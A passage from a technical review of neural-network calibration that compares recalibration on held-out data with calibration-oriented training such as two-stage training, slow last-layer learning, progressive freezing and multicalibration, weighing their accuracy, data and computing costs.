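| SAM | 0.020 | 0.067 | 0.089 | 0.017 |

The cancellation fails again in the SAM row. With log loss the network was already well calibrated, and label smoothing and focal loss more than tripled its ECE. Of the three methods, only CalMO never made calibration worse. With Muon, though, its lead over focal loss is uncertain because the focal loss result varied by about 0.017 between runs.

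CalMO also raised the training ECE slightly with every optimiser, for example from 0.003 to 0.008 with Muon. Like label smoothing, it improved calibration on new data by making calibration slightly worse on the training data.

These networks trained for only 10,000 steps, or about 28 epochs, and reached 75% to 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 50-layer networks of Mukhoti and colleagues reached about 95%. It isn't clear that the same ranking would hold for networks trained that fully.

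### Starting from a trained network

Nearly all the results in this section come from networks trained from scratch with the modified loss, including those on label smoothing, the entropy penalty, focal loss, meta-calibration and CalMO. These results don't show the effect of fine-tuning an existing classifier, trained with log loss, for a few epochs with a different objective.

The formulas suggest that the answer depends on the objective. Suppose we fine-tune the model in the running example, which has a margin of 4 on every training example, with label smoothing of 0.2. Its confidence of 0.982 is above the target of 0.9, so the gradient pushes the margin down towards 2.2. If the margins on new inputs shrink by the same factor, the result is the same as temperature scaling with $T = 1.82$. The entropy penalty with $\beta = 0.5$ would have almost the same effect.

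Focal loss, by contrast, would nearly stop training on these examples, because with $\gamma = 3$ the factor $g$ is only about 0.00002 at a confidence of 0.982. The small remaining gradient would still push the margin up, so focal loss can prevent large margins from forming but can't directly reduce them. Weight decay might reduce them indirectly by shrinking the weights a little at every step, since the opposing loss gradient would be tiny. A good result from training with focal loss from scratch is therefore weak evidence that a short fine-tuning run with it would work.

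Direct evidence is scarce. In *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025) fine-tuned an existing ImageNet classifier with a calibration loss, but they used it to steer an image generator. Their main result is a 3% improvement in a measure of image quality, which on its own is weak evidence about calibration.

Their loss sorts predictions into bins but then adds up one term per prediction, $\sqrt{(r_i - c_i)^2 + \beta}$, where $\beta$ is now a small smoothing constant. It doesn't average within bins, so the bins have no effect. For predictions that are right 90% of the time, this loss is lowest at a confidence close to 1, so it can't be what calibrates them.

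Fine-tuning can also undo good calibration. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) fine-tuned language models on new tasks and then asked them to rate their confidence in their answers to a separate set of questions. In one setting, standard fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of these ratings by 14.7 points, while a method that adapts the learning rate to the loss worsened it by 9.1 points. Neither method had a calibration objective, so the study doesn't show whether one would have prevented the damage. But a calibration objective added to fine-tuning may first have to make up for the harm done by the fine-tuning itself.

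## Freezing the features and retraining the last layers

Some methods fall between correcting a frozen network's outputs and fine-tuning all its weights. They fit the last layers on the training data and either freeze the backbone or train it at a different speed. Several teams report better results this way than with temperature scaling. By the earlier argument against reusing training data, these methods should do little for calibration, because a network's high confidence already looks justified on examples it has learned.

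### Two-stage training

Jordahn and Olmos (2024), in *Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers for Calibrated Neural Networks*, propose a procedure they call two-stage training:

1. Train the whole network with log loss on the training set, and keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss.
2. Freeze the layers that extract features.
3. Replace the last, fully connected layers with new ones that have random weights.
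4. Train only the new layers on the same training images with the same loss, and again keep the epoch with the lowest validation loss.

No step uses a calibration objective. In the main experiments, the backbone was a wide residual network (WideResNet) that turns each image into 640 features. The new part has three layers, which reduce the 640 features to $3Z$ numbers, then to $Z$, and then to one logit per class. The experiments covered six values of $Z$ between 2 and 512. The second stage needs little training, with the lowest validation loss coming after 1.2 epochs on average, while the first stage could run for up to 600.

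The new layers have an advantage over any recalibration map because the features contain more information than the logits. Every function of the logits is also a function of the features, so the best classifier on the features has a refinement error no higher than that of the original outputs. That classifier still can't recover information that the features have lost.

Jordahn and Olmos suggest instead that joint training lets a network move its training examples arbitrarily far from the decision boundary, and that freezing the features prevents this. This can only be part of the explanation, because if the frozen features separate the training classes, the new layers can still enlarge every margin by increasing their own weights.

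The results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were as follows. The variational version appears in the table for comparison, and the next subsection explains it.

| Method | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 ECE | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.059 | 0.494 | 0.217 | 2.259 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.044 | 0.297 | 0.152 | 1.371 |
| Two-stage training | 0.022 | 0.248 | 0.071 | 1.133 |
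| Variational version | 0.013 | 0.262 | 0.058 | 1.202 |

Accuracy stayed within half a point of the original network's, so better probabilities account for almost all of the gain. The extra layers alone don't explain the gain, because when Jordahn and Olmos trained the enlarged network in a single stage on CIFAR-10, its ECE was 0.067, slightly worse than the original's. A small vision transformer's ECE fell from 0.137 to 0.018, a larger improvement than the WideResNet's.

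Two-stage training did little to help a small convolutional network that had almost the same accuracy on training and test images. The network had hardly any overconfidence to remove, and its ECE was already 0.010. Two-stage training lowered the ECE to 0.008 at one width, but accuracy fell by nearly two points. At the other widths that kept at least reasonable accuracy, the ECE rose to between 0.024 and 0.039.

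### The variational version

In the variational version, the new layers don't compute a single vector $z$ of $Z$ features for each image. They compute a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each feature, and training draws $z$ at random from the resulting normal distribution. The loss is

$$-\ln p_y(z) + \frac{1}{2Z}\sum_{j=1}^{Z}\bigl(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\bigr)$$

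The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a standard normal distribution, divided by $Z$ so that it doesn't dominate. It is zero when every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. A feature with mean 3 and standard deviation 1 adds 9 to the sum, so the term heavily penalizes the large features that produce large margins.

To classify a new image, the network draws $z$ several times and averages the probabilities. If two draws give a two-class model margins of 4 and −1, the probabilities for the first class are 0.982 and 0.269, which average to 0.63. An image far from the decision boundary keeps its high confidence because every draw gives similar probabilities. With $Z = 128$ on CIFAR-10, going from one draw to ten lowered the ECE from 0.028 to 0.013 and raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.6%.

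The variational version has better ECE than the simpler method on both datasets in the table, but worse log loss, which is a proper scoring rule. Its log loss was also worse on SVHN, the third dataset, at 0.220 against 0.184.

### How solid the two-stage results are

Jordahn and Olmos trained each original network only once and repeated the second stage with ten random initialisations, so their error bars leave out the variation between original networks. That variation can be considerable. In a later study by Kalampalikis and colleagues, the accuracy of an ordinary 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points over five runs.

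Calibration also depends on the width $Z$. On CIFAR-10, the ECE of two-stage training ranged from 0.021 to 0.040 for widths of 8 and above, and the widest version was barely better than temperature scaling. The main results include only the best-performing configurations, which gives two-stage training an advantage over a baseline with no settings to choose.

The weakest point is probably the baseline. Jordahn and Olmos describe their validation splits but not how, or on which images, they fitted the temperature. Their temperature-scaled network still had an ECE of 0.152 on CIFAR-100, whereas Wang and Zhang (2024), in *Calibration Bottleneck*, recalibrated ordinary networks on the same dataset and got an ECE of 0.026 to 0.027. The networks were different, but a gap this large suggests that the temperature in the two-stage experiments was far from the best one. Two-stage training might have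 a much smaller advantage, or none, over a network with a well-fitted temperature.

Jordahn and Olmos also report that two-stage training lowered the loss on the training set, and they take this as a sign that the method isn't simply a regulariser against overfitting. On CIFAR-100 the training loss fell from 0.116 to 0.089. However, they used 5% of the original training images as the validation set. If the reported loss covers all the original images, and the validation images have about the same loss as the test images, that 5% accounts for 0.113 of the 0.116. The loss on the images the network trained on would then have risen from about 0.003 to 0.034, as it would with a regulariser. The same calculation for CIFAR-10 shows a fall, so the evidence is mixed.

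Replications have been fairly successful. In *A Reproducibility Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, Khodaverdian, Banzuzi and Deckenbach (2025) reproduced most of the main results, with a slight deviation on CIFAR-100. They also found that using focal loss in the first stage improved calibration further. However, in *A Replication Study of Decoupling Feature Extraction and Classification Layers*, the notes to an earlier coursework version of the project, JohannaDK writes that the team couldn't fully replicate the CIFAR-100 results and that the size of the new layers could greatly affect the outcome.

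Kalampalikis and colleagues, who include Pablo Olmos, an author of the original paper, reran two-stage training with its default settings and had more trouble. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 52.7% with a ResNet and 62.7% with a WideResNet, compared with 65.0% and 69.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, it worked about as well as in the original paper.

### Training the last layer slowly

Kalampalikis and colleagues avoid the second stage altogether. Their *Calibration in One Go* trains the network and a calibrator together, and they derive it from a game between a leader and a follower. The leader is the calibrator, which chooses its parameters in anticipation of the follower's response. The follower is the rest of the network, which minimises its own loss given the leader's choice. An exact solution would be too expensive, so they update both on every batch:

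$$\theta_{\text{cal}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{cal}} - \lambda_c \nabla_{\theta_{\text{cal}}} L \qquad \theta_{\text{net}} \leftarrow \theta_{\text{net}} - \lambda_f \nabla_{\theta_{\text{net}}} L \qquad \lambda_c < \lambda_f$$

For both, $L$ is the ordinary log loss on the training batch. The version they recommend adds no parameters, because the network's own last layer acts as the calibrator. In practice, this is ordinary training with a much lower learning rate for the last layer, for example 0.00001 against 0.001 on CIFAR-100.

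Both players in the game minimise the same loss on the same images, so their best joint solution is also the best solution for ordinary training. Any gain in calibration must therefore come from the path that training takes and from where it stops.

Kalampalikis and colleagues cut their two learning rates tenfold every ten epochs, but describe this schedule only for their own method. The ordinary networks used a rate of 0.0001 for up to 300 epochs. In their method, the last layer's learning rate on CIFAR-100 adds up to about 0.00011 over all epochs, roughly what the ordinary network's last layer gets in a single epoch. The optimiser was Adam, whose step size depends mainly on the learning rate, so the last layer had little opportunity to build up large weights. The experiments don't include a network with the same schedule and one learning rate for all layers, so they can't separate the effect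 of the slow last layer from that of the schedule.

The main results, averaged over five runs of a 101-layer ResNet, were as follows.

| Method | Data for the last step | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 90.5% | 0.64 | 65.0% | 2.98 |
| Temperature scaling | Validation | 90.5% | 0.38 | 65.0% | 1.78 |
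| Matrix scaling | Validation | 90.7% | 0.28 | 46.4% | 19.10 |
| Slow last layer | Training | 89.9% | 0.38 | 70.5% | 1.08 |
| Matrix scaling, trained jointly | Training | 89.3% | 0.41 | 67.7% | 1.93 |

On CIFAR-100, the slow last layer beat temperature scaling by 0.70 in log loss and 5.4 points in accuracy. A simple model gives a rough estimate of how much the higher accuracy contributed to the log loss gap. Suppose every prediction has a confidence equal to the accuracy, and the remaining probability is spread evenly over the other 99 classes. Raising the accuracy from 65.0% to 70.5% then lowers the log loss by 0.29, about two fifths of the gap.

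Results with a WideResNet support this. The slow last layer was less accurate than the temperature-scaled network (67.9% against 69.5%) but still had a lower log loss, though its advantage shrank to 0.25. So part of the gain on CIFAR-100 comes from better probabilities, at least compared with this baseline.

But the baseline again looks weak. For temperature scaling alone, Kalampalikis and colleagues used the original implementation by Guo and colleagues, which searches over $T$ itself and may stop too soon. The scaled ResNet had an ECE of 0.189 on CIFAR-100, several times what Wang and Zhang found after recalibration. On a dataset of face photographs with 40 yes-or-no attributes, scaling raised the average log loss from 0.23 to 0.24, which a well-fitted temperature for each attribute should rarely do.

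The choice of epoch may also have put temperature scaling at a small disadvantage. Kalampalikis and colleagues kept the epoch with the lowest validation Brier score before scaling, citing Berta and colleagues, who actually recommend choosing the epoch by its loss after scaling. Berta and colleagues found a gain of about 3% from this on CIFAR-100, which is far too small to explain a difference of 0.70.

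The two versions of matrix scaling come closest in these experiments to isolating the effect of the data used for fitting, although joint training also changes the backbone. On CIFAR-10 both have 110 parameters, but one fits them on 10,000 validation images after training and the other on the training images during training. Fitting on the validation images gave a log loss of 0.28 and an ECE of 0.007, against 0.41 and 0.057 for joint training. The slow last layer also had a higher ECE, at 0.053. On CIFAR-100 matrix scaling has 10,100 parameters and the validation set had only 2,500 images, so the fit failed completely, while the jointly trained version remained usable. Held-out data therefore gave better results when there were enough images for the number of parameters, and much worse results when there were too few.

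### Transformers and corrupted images

Kalampalikis and colleagues also trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10. The slow last layer and temperature scaling both had a log loss of 0.76, but the slow last layer was more accurate (75.0% against 73.5%). Matrix scaling on the validation data had the lowest log loss, at 0.74. When they trained the temperature or the matrix jointly with the transformer, the log loss was 0.81, the same as with no correction.

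They then tested the ResNets on corrupted versions of the test images, for example with added noise or blur, without fitting anything again.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 log loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.3% | 2.03 | 45.9% | 5.70 |
| Temperature scaling | 74.3% | 1.19 | 45.9% | 3.32 |
| Slow last layer | 68.8% | 1.57 | 44.1% | 2.88 |
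| Label smoothing | 74.2% | 1.03 | 47.1% | 2.54 |
| Variational two-stage training | 73.9% | 0.91 | 38.4% | 2.66 |

The corruption hurt the slow last layer more than the others. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 5.5 points below ordinary training's, and its log loss was clearly worse than temperature scaling's. On CIFAR-100, it kept its advantage in log loss, but its accuracy went from 5.4 points ahead to 1.8 points behind. Matrix scaling, fitted on clean validation images, had the best log loss on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, at 0.84.

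Two-stage training did well on corrupted images in Jordahn and Olmos's own tests. On CIFAR-100, its ECE was 0.174, compared with 0.296 for temperature scaling and 0.405 for the original network. However, it was generally worse than the original network at distinguishing unfamiliar kinds of images from familiar ones.

### Over-compressed features

Wang and Zhang call one network more calibratable than another if it has a lower calibration error after the same correction on held-out data. A network that is better calibrated straight after training can be less calibratable. When they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, increasing the weight decay lowered the raw ECE up to a point, but the ECE after temperature scaling kept rising. Temperature scaling still almost always lowered the ECE.

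To find the cause, they froze trained networks and fitted a linear classifier to the features at each depth. Accuracy rose with depth, but the ECE after recalibration fell through the early layers and rose steeply in the last few. In the 18-layer ResNet, going from layer 15 to layer 17 added only 0.14 points of accuracy and made calibration much worse. A linear classifier on an earlier layer would have been almost as accurate and easier to calibrate.

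They attribute the rise to over-compression, meaning that the last layers discard too much information about the input. They measured compression by estimating how many bits it takes to encode the features to a given precision, and by training a decoder to reconstruct the image from the features. The reconstruction error jumped in the same late layers where calibration got worse, and weight decay made both worse. Compression could hurt calibration by making ambiguous images look like typical members of one class, so that no later correction can tell them apart. This would also limit two-stage training, because its new layers receive the compressed features.

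To test whether compression causes poor calibration, and doesn't just correlate with it, Wang and Zhang froze the top layers early in training. This could improve calibration after recalibration without much loss of accuracy, but the result depended heavily on which layers they froze and when. Their method, progressively layer-peeled training, avoids having to choose a single set of layers and time to freeze them. It divides the network into groups of layers and freezes them one at a time, starting from the output. With five groups and 350 epochs, for example, the last group would train for 70 epochs, the one before it for 140, and the earliest layers for all 350.

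This is the reverse of two-stage training, which freezes the early layers and retrains the last ones. But both methods limit how long the last layers can adapt to training examples that the rest of the network has already fitted. The slow last layer of Kalampalikis and colleagues has a similar effect.

Wang and Zhang compared several training methods on four image datasets with two architectures, five runs each. The table shows CIFAR-100 results for one architecture. All errors were measured after recalibration.

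| Training method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.8% | 0.026 | 0.99 |
| Weight decay | 77.3% | 0.046 | 0.92 |
| Label smoothing | 76.2% | 0.044 | 1.05 |
| MMCE penalty | 72.5% | 0.023 | 1.03 |
| Focal loss | 74.2% | 0.012 | 0.92 |
| Progressive freezing | 75.5% | 0.009 | 0.86 |

Progressive freezing had the best average rank on both architectures. ECE alone isn't enough here, because weight decay nearly doubled ECE compared with standard training, yet log loss fell because accuracy rose by 3.5 points. A network can be less calibratable in Wang and Zhang's sense and still give better probabilities overall.

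These results are consistent with the need for held-out data. Progressive freezing uses the training set to produce a network that is easier to correct, but the correction still uses held-out labels.

### What the validation set still does

Two-stage training and the slow last layer fit all their weights on training data, but both rely on a validation set. Jordahn and Olmos used 5% to 15% of the training images to decide when to stop each stage. Kalampalikis and colleagues held out 5% to 20% to choose the learning rates and the epoch to keep. Their claim to need no calibration set is true in the sense that no gradient step uses the held-out labels.

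In the running example, suppose the second stage starts with a margin of 0 on every input, and the margin grows equally on training images and new ones. All the training predictions are right, so the training loss keeps falling as the margin grows. On the validation set, where 90% of predictions are right, the log loss falls to a minimum of 0.325 at a margin of 2.2 and then rises. Stopping at the minimum gives a confidence of 0.9, the same as fitting a temperature of 1.82 to the finished network. If training continued until the margin was 4 again, the validation loss would return to 0.418.

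In this example, the training data determine the direction of the change and the validation data determine its size. Real networks have different margins on different inputs, so the stopping epoch and the temperature wouldn't match exactly. Still, the example suggests a simple reason why training on memorised images can produce a calibrated classifier. Consistent with this, the new layers in the two-stage experiments reached their best validation loss after little more than one epoch.

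New layers can also be fitted on held-out images instead of the training data. *Post-hoc Calibration of Neural Networks by g-Layers* (2020) describes doing this with layers added on top of a frozen network's logits. On CIFAR-10, the original network was trained on 45,000 images and the new layers on the other 5,000. A large set of new layers easily became very well calibrated on those 5,000 images. It was less well calibrated on the test set, but still far better than the original network. This is a milder form of the overfitting that made matrix scaling fail on CIFAR-100.

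As a compromise, the paper also suggests training the new layers first on the training set and then briefly on the held-out set, with the original network frozen throughout. This would use the larger dataset to fit the many weights and the fresh labels for the final adjustment. Jordahn and Olmos retrained their new layers only on the training images, so their experiments don't show whether a final adjustment on fresh labels would have improved calibration further.

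## The price in labelled data, accuracy and computing

The network can't train on labelled examples held out for recalibration. A smaller training set usually lowers accuracy, so holding out a split sacrifices some refinement for better calibration. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how overconfident the network was and how much accuracy the held-out examples would have added.

Suppose the error rate of the running example is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of training examples, though real learning curves vary. When trained on all the labels, the model is 90% accurate and has its usual margin of 4. The table shows the effect of holding out some of the labels for recalibration, assuming the recalibration works perfectly.

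| Share of labels held out | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no recalibration | 90.0% | 0.418 |
| 10% | 89.5% | 0.337 |
| 40% | 87.1% | 0.385 |

Holding out 10% of the labelled data for recalibration adds 0.012 of refinement error and removes 0.093 of calibration error. Holding out 40% cancels about two thirds of the gain. If the model is only slightly overconfident, holding out even 10% does more harm than good. With a margin of 2.5 instead of 4, for example, the log loss is 0.329 without recalibration and 0.337 with 10% held out for it.

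Fitting a temperature takes far less than 10% of a large dataset. With 50,000 labels, holding out 1,000 would raise the example's log loss by about 0.002 through lower accuracy and by about 0.0005 through sampling error in the fitted temperature.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, needed far fewer labelled questions. Their model, Laya, reads a text and a list of options and gives each option a probability. They sorted 1,065 test questions into four groups by type and number of options, and the average ECE over the groups was 0.143. Fitting one temperature per group lowered it to 0.073, and ten labelled questions per group were enough to lower it to 0.089. Platt scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression needed about 20, 40 and 80 questions per group to do comparably well. These averages are rough, because two of the groups were so small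 that a perfectly calibrated model could have scored as badly by chance. The labels came from another language model.

### Worst-group calibration

Some corrections need much more data than fitting a temperature does, such as those for a model that is calibrated on average but wrong about particular groups of people. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant a 20% risk of default, and the true risk is 10% for half of the applicants and 30% for the other half. The model is perfectly calibrated overall, but its estimate is off by 10 points for each half.

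The worst-group calibration error is the largest calibration error in any group from a chosen list $G$:

$$\max_{g \in G}\; \text{smECE}(f \text{ on group } g)$$

smECE is a version of ECE that smooths predictions instead of sorting them into bins. The goal of multicalibration is to make calibration error small in every group at once, including groups that overlap.

Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, asked whether it is worth taking data away from training to achieve this. They compared three options:

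- training on all the data and stopping there
- training on part of the data and fitting an ordinary correction, such as isotonic regression, on the rest
- training on part of the data and running a multicalibration algorithm on the rest

They tested two multicalibration algorithms. The first, HKRR, repeatedly finds a group and a range of predictions where the model is off, and shifts those predictions until no large error remains. The second, HJZ, reaches the same goal by simulating a game between two players. For each dataset they defined 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as women, or married people over 60.

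They ran these algorithms more than 40,000 times on over 1,000 separately trained models, using five tabular datasets and holding out between 5% and 100% of the training data for post-processing. The clearest trade-off appeared on a dataset of 114,000 mortgage applications from Texas, where small neural networks predicted which applications the lender accepted. The worst-group error was lowest when 40% of the data went to post-processing. Accuracy was highest with 10%, about two points above its level with 40%.

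Those two points reflect both the smaller training set and the multicalibration algorithm, which can change the predicted class by moving predictions across 0.5. They also overstate the accuracy loss for anyone who only wants to fit a temperature. Hansen and colleagues note that the trade-off shows mainly when 40% to 80% of the data is held out, which few practitioners would do.

Plain training often leaves support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes badly calibrated, and the multicalibration algorithms almost always lowered their worst-group error by 0.05 or more. Neural networks, random forests and logistic regression are usually better calibrated after plain training, and post-processing lowered their worst-group error noticeably only on the mortgage data, by 0.03 to 0.07. On the other four tabular datasets, post-processing hardly improved on plain training of a small neural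 network. The gains were at most about 0.01 on three of them and not statistically significant on the fourth, where the task is to predict which of 11,000 US households make at least ten medical visits a year.

| Model | Worst-group error, all data in training | Worst-group error, isotonic regression | Accuracy, all data in training | Accuracy, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.086 | 0.089 | 86.4% | 86.4% |
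| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.084 | 86.3% | 86.2% |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.097 | 86.6% | 86.3% |
| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.218 | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.186 | 85.0% | 83.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.122 | 71.4% | 83.1% |

Only naive Bayes, which was already badly miscalibrated, had a lower worst-group error after isotonic regression. The standard deviations over five splits are often around 0.02, so most of the other differences in worst-group error are within the noise. The smallest groups make up about 0.5% of each dataset, or 55 households here, so even a well-calibrated model will have a sizeable measured error in its worst group by chance.

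On the same dataset, HKRR oddly gives all six models the same worst-group error (0.104) and accuracy (83.5%), to the third decimal. This would happen if the best setting gave the entire training set to HKRR and left the original model untrained. In that case HKRR replaced the support vector machine and the decision tree instead of correcting them.

### Larger models and larger datasets

Holding out data for recalibration can do less harm when the dataset is large. Hansen and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to recognise toxic comments in a set of 450,000. Isotonic regression on held-out comments cut the model's ECE from 0.021 to 0.002, and accuracy was 91.6%, against 91.5% for the network trained on all the data. They held out either 20% or 40% of the training data, so losing at least a fifth of it did no visible harm. A pretrained model probably needs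 fewer labels than one trained from scratch. Isotonic regression also nearly halved the worst-group error, from 0.060 to 0.032, while both multicalibration algorithms reduced it only to 0.043.

For a 56-layer ResNet trained from scratch on Amazon reviews, isotonic regression lowered ECE from 0.039 to 0.005, but accuracy also fell from 86.7% to 86.3%. The worst-group error only fell from 0.094 to 0.078. HKRR reduced this error to 0.047, but with an accuracy of 84.8%.

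Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026), in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration*, conclude from these experiments that such a method must achieve better multicalibration by splitting the data than by training on all of it. Theory suggests that this takes a lot of data. They estimate that standard multicalibration algorithms need around $1/\varepsilon^4$ examples for an error of $\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes about 16 times as many. For histogram binning, which ignores groups, the guarantee given earlier implies that halving the error takes about four times as many examples for a fixed number of bins.

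### Post-processing on the training data

Hansen and colleagues also tried doing without a held-out split, training each tabular model on all the training data and then running the multicalibration algorithms on the same examples. On the mortgage data, this worked about as well as holding data out for nearly every model, and it lowered the worst-group error of the small neural networks corrected with HKRR by 0.025. On a dataset of credit card defaults, reusing the training data raised the worst-group error of many models by 0.05 to 0.1.

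Dataset size may explain much of this. Reusing the training set was clearly harmful on the three smallest datasets, which have 11,000, 30,000 and 45,000 examples, but usually made little difference on the two largest, which have 114,000 and about 196,000. A model probably memorises less of a larger training set, so its errors on that set are more like its errors on new data, and a correction can learn from them. This is a guess, because there are only five datasets and they also differ in other ways.

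### Getting the labels back

There are three common ways to fit a correction on examples the model hasn't seen without permanently losing them for training.

**Cross-fitting** scores every example with a model that didn't train on it. With five folds, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled examples at random into five equal folds.
2. Train five networks, each on four of the folds.
3. Run each network on the fold it didn't see, and store the logits and labels.
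4. Pool the stored logits and fit one correction to all of them.
5. Train a final network on all the examples and apply the correction to its outputs.

Suppose there are 1,000 labelled examples and every network has a margin of 4 on every prediction, as in the running example.

| Trained on folds | Scored fold | Correct out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 176 |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 181 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | 178 |
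| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 | 182 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 173 |

The total is 890 correct out of 1,000, so the fitted confidence is 0.89 and the temperature is $4/\ln(0.89/0.11) = 1.91$. The final network trains on all 1,000 examples instead of 800 and is right 90% of the time, so it is underconfident by one percentage point. Its log loss is 0.326, and the best possible is 0.325. If we had trained one network on 800 examples and fitted the temperature on the other 200, its accuracy would have stayed at 89% and its log loss could not have gone below 0.347.

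Cross-fitting assumes that the final network is as overconfident as the five that produced the scores. The labelled data can't be used to test this, since the final network has trained on all of it. Five runs on 80% of the data plus one run on all of it take as much computing as five full runs. That is trivial for a boosted-tree model on a small table but infeasible for most large networks.

The idea of fitting a second model to cross-validated predictions is much older than deep learning. *Prevalidated ridge regression is a highly-efficient drop-in replacement for logistic regression* (2024) traces it to work by David Wolpert in 1992, by Platt, and by Robert Tibshirani and Bradley Efron in 2002. Berta and colleagues fitted their corrections to pooled predictions from eight folds in their tabular experiments on structured matrix scaling. The pooled scores aren't independent, because they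 come from different networks with overlapping training sets. *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025) notes this dependence and describes a variant that fits a separate correction in each fold.

The calibration tool in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, offers the five-step procedure above as one of two settings. The other setting keeps all five models, each with its own correction, and averages their probabilities, so no final model trains on all the data. If four of the five models in the example choose class 1 with a confidence of 0.89 and one chooses class 0 with the same confidence, the average for class 1 is 0.73. The procedure does not check whether 73% of such inputs belong to class 1.

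Cross-fitting takes much less computing if only the correction has to be fitted several times. Wang, Yu and Ming (2026), in *Residual Calibration via Local Feature-Space Refinement*, first apply an ordinary correction such as temperature scaling, then adjust each prediction using the labels of held-out examples with similar features. Because both steps need held-out labels, the researchers cross-fit the first correction within the held-out split, and they train the network only once.

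**Retraining on everything** is simpler. It means fitting the temperature on a held-out split, then training a new network on all the data and keeping the old temperature. This assumes that the two networks' logits have the same scale. If the retrained network in the running example had a margin of 5 instead of 4, the old temperature of 1.82 would give a confidence of 0.94, and the ECE would be 0.04 instead of zero.

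Retraining is also awkward for models that use validation data to decide when to stop training. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical tables, merges training and validation data for the final fit only for models that don't use validation data during training. It keeps the split for boosted trees and neural networks.

**Reusing an existing validation set** takes no extra labels. Berta and colleagues did this in their early-stopping experiments on tabular data, where the validation set was 16% of the data. Reuse assumes that choosing a model on this set hasn't made the model look much better there than it really is. That risk is small when fitting a single temperature.

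Recalibrating a neural network often takes no data away from training, because most networks already have a validation set. The data advantage of fine-tuning is therefore smaller than it seems. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025), for example, lists training on the full dataset as a benefit of building calibration into the loss, but developers still have to choose the strength of that loss, normally using held-out labels.

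*Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) notes that benchmarks can't directly compare a network trained on a reduced set with networks trained on the full one. It instead splits the test set in half at random, fits the temperature on one half and measures on the other, then repeats this five times and averages the results. This makes comparisons fairer, but a deployed system has no labelled test set to use this way.

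### Computing and tuning

Fitting the correction takes almost no computing. Khan and Misri's calculations for all 1,065 questions took about 21 milliseconds in numpy, a Python library for arrays, and they describe labelling as the real work. The network also has to process the held-out examples once, which usually takes little computing. But Manokhin and Grønhaug found that this step greatly increased the training time of TabICL, which is slow at making predictions. For CatBoost, calibration often shortened training overall, because training on fewer examples saved more time than the calibration took.

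Some corrections also slow down every later prediction. In the same experiments, Venn–Abers prediction increased the processor time for predictions by 140% on average and Platt scaling increased it by 47%, while beta calibration and isotonic regression made almost no difference.

Multicalibration algorithms take far more computing time. Hansen and colleagues needed one to two hours per tabular model to try all the settings on about 100,000 held-out examples, and the best settings varied between datasets. Hansen and colleagues recommend trying Platt scaling and isotonic regression first because they have no settings to tune.

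The computing needed for fine-tuning depends on the size of the network. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) timed several methods on language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using one graphics processor (GPU). Their own method, CALM, trains the model with log loss while adjusting a temperature and an offset for every word in the vocabulary, to spread out the model's predictions on held-out inputs. The last column is the time per run multiplied by the number of settings they tried when the training and test questions came from the same collection.

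| Method | Time per run | Peak memory | Settings tried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Under 1 minute | 15 GB | None | Under 1 minute |
| Label smoothing | 10 minutes | 20 GB | 1 | 10 minutes |
| Entropy penalty | 35 minutes | 20 GB | 4 | 2.3 hours |
| CALM | 2 hours | 38 GB | 6 | 12 hours |

Half a day on one GPU is a manageable amount of computing, but these runs used a method that trains only small matrices added to a compressed model. Updating all 8 billion weights would take more.

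Recalibration can be the more laborious choice when one network does many tasks. Kalampalikis and colleagues needed a separate temperature for each of the 40 attributes in their face photographs, whereas their slowly trained last layer added only one learning rate to tune, regardless of the number of tasks.

### Access, side effects and upkeep

| | Recalibration | Calibration fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
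| Model | Its outputs on held-out examples | All the weights, plus the code to train them |
| Data | Held-out labels | The training set, and usually validation labels |
| When the data change | New labels and a quick refit | New labels, another training run and perhaps more tuning |
| To check before use | Calibration, and accuracy if the correction can reorder classes | Everything the model does |

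Recalibration needs so little that the stored predictions for every experiment in *CalArena*, which Berta and colleagues published, take up only 1.71 GB.

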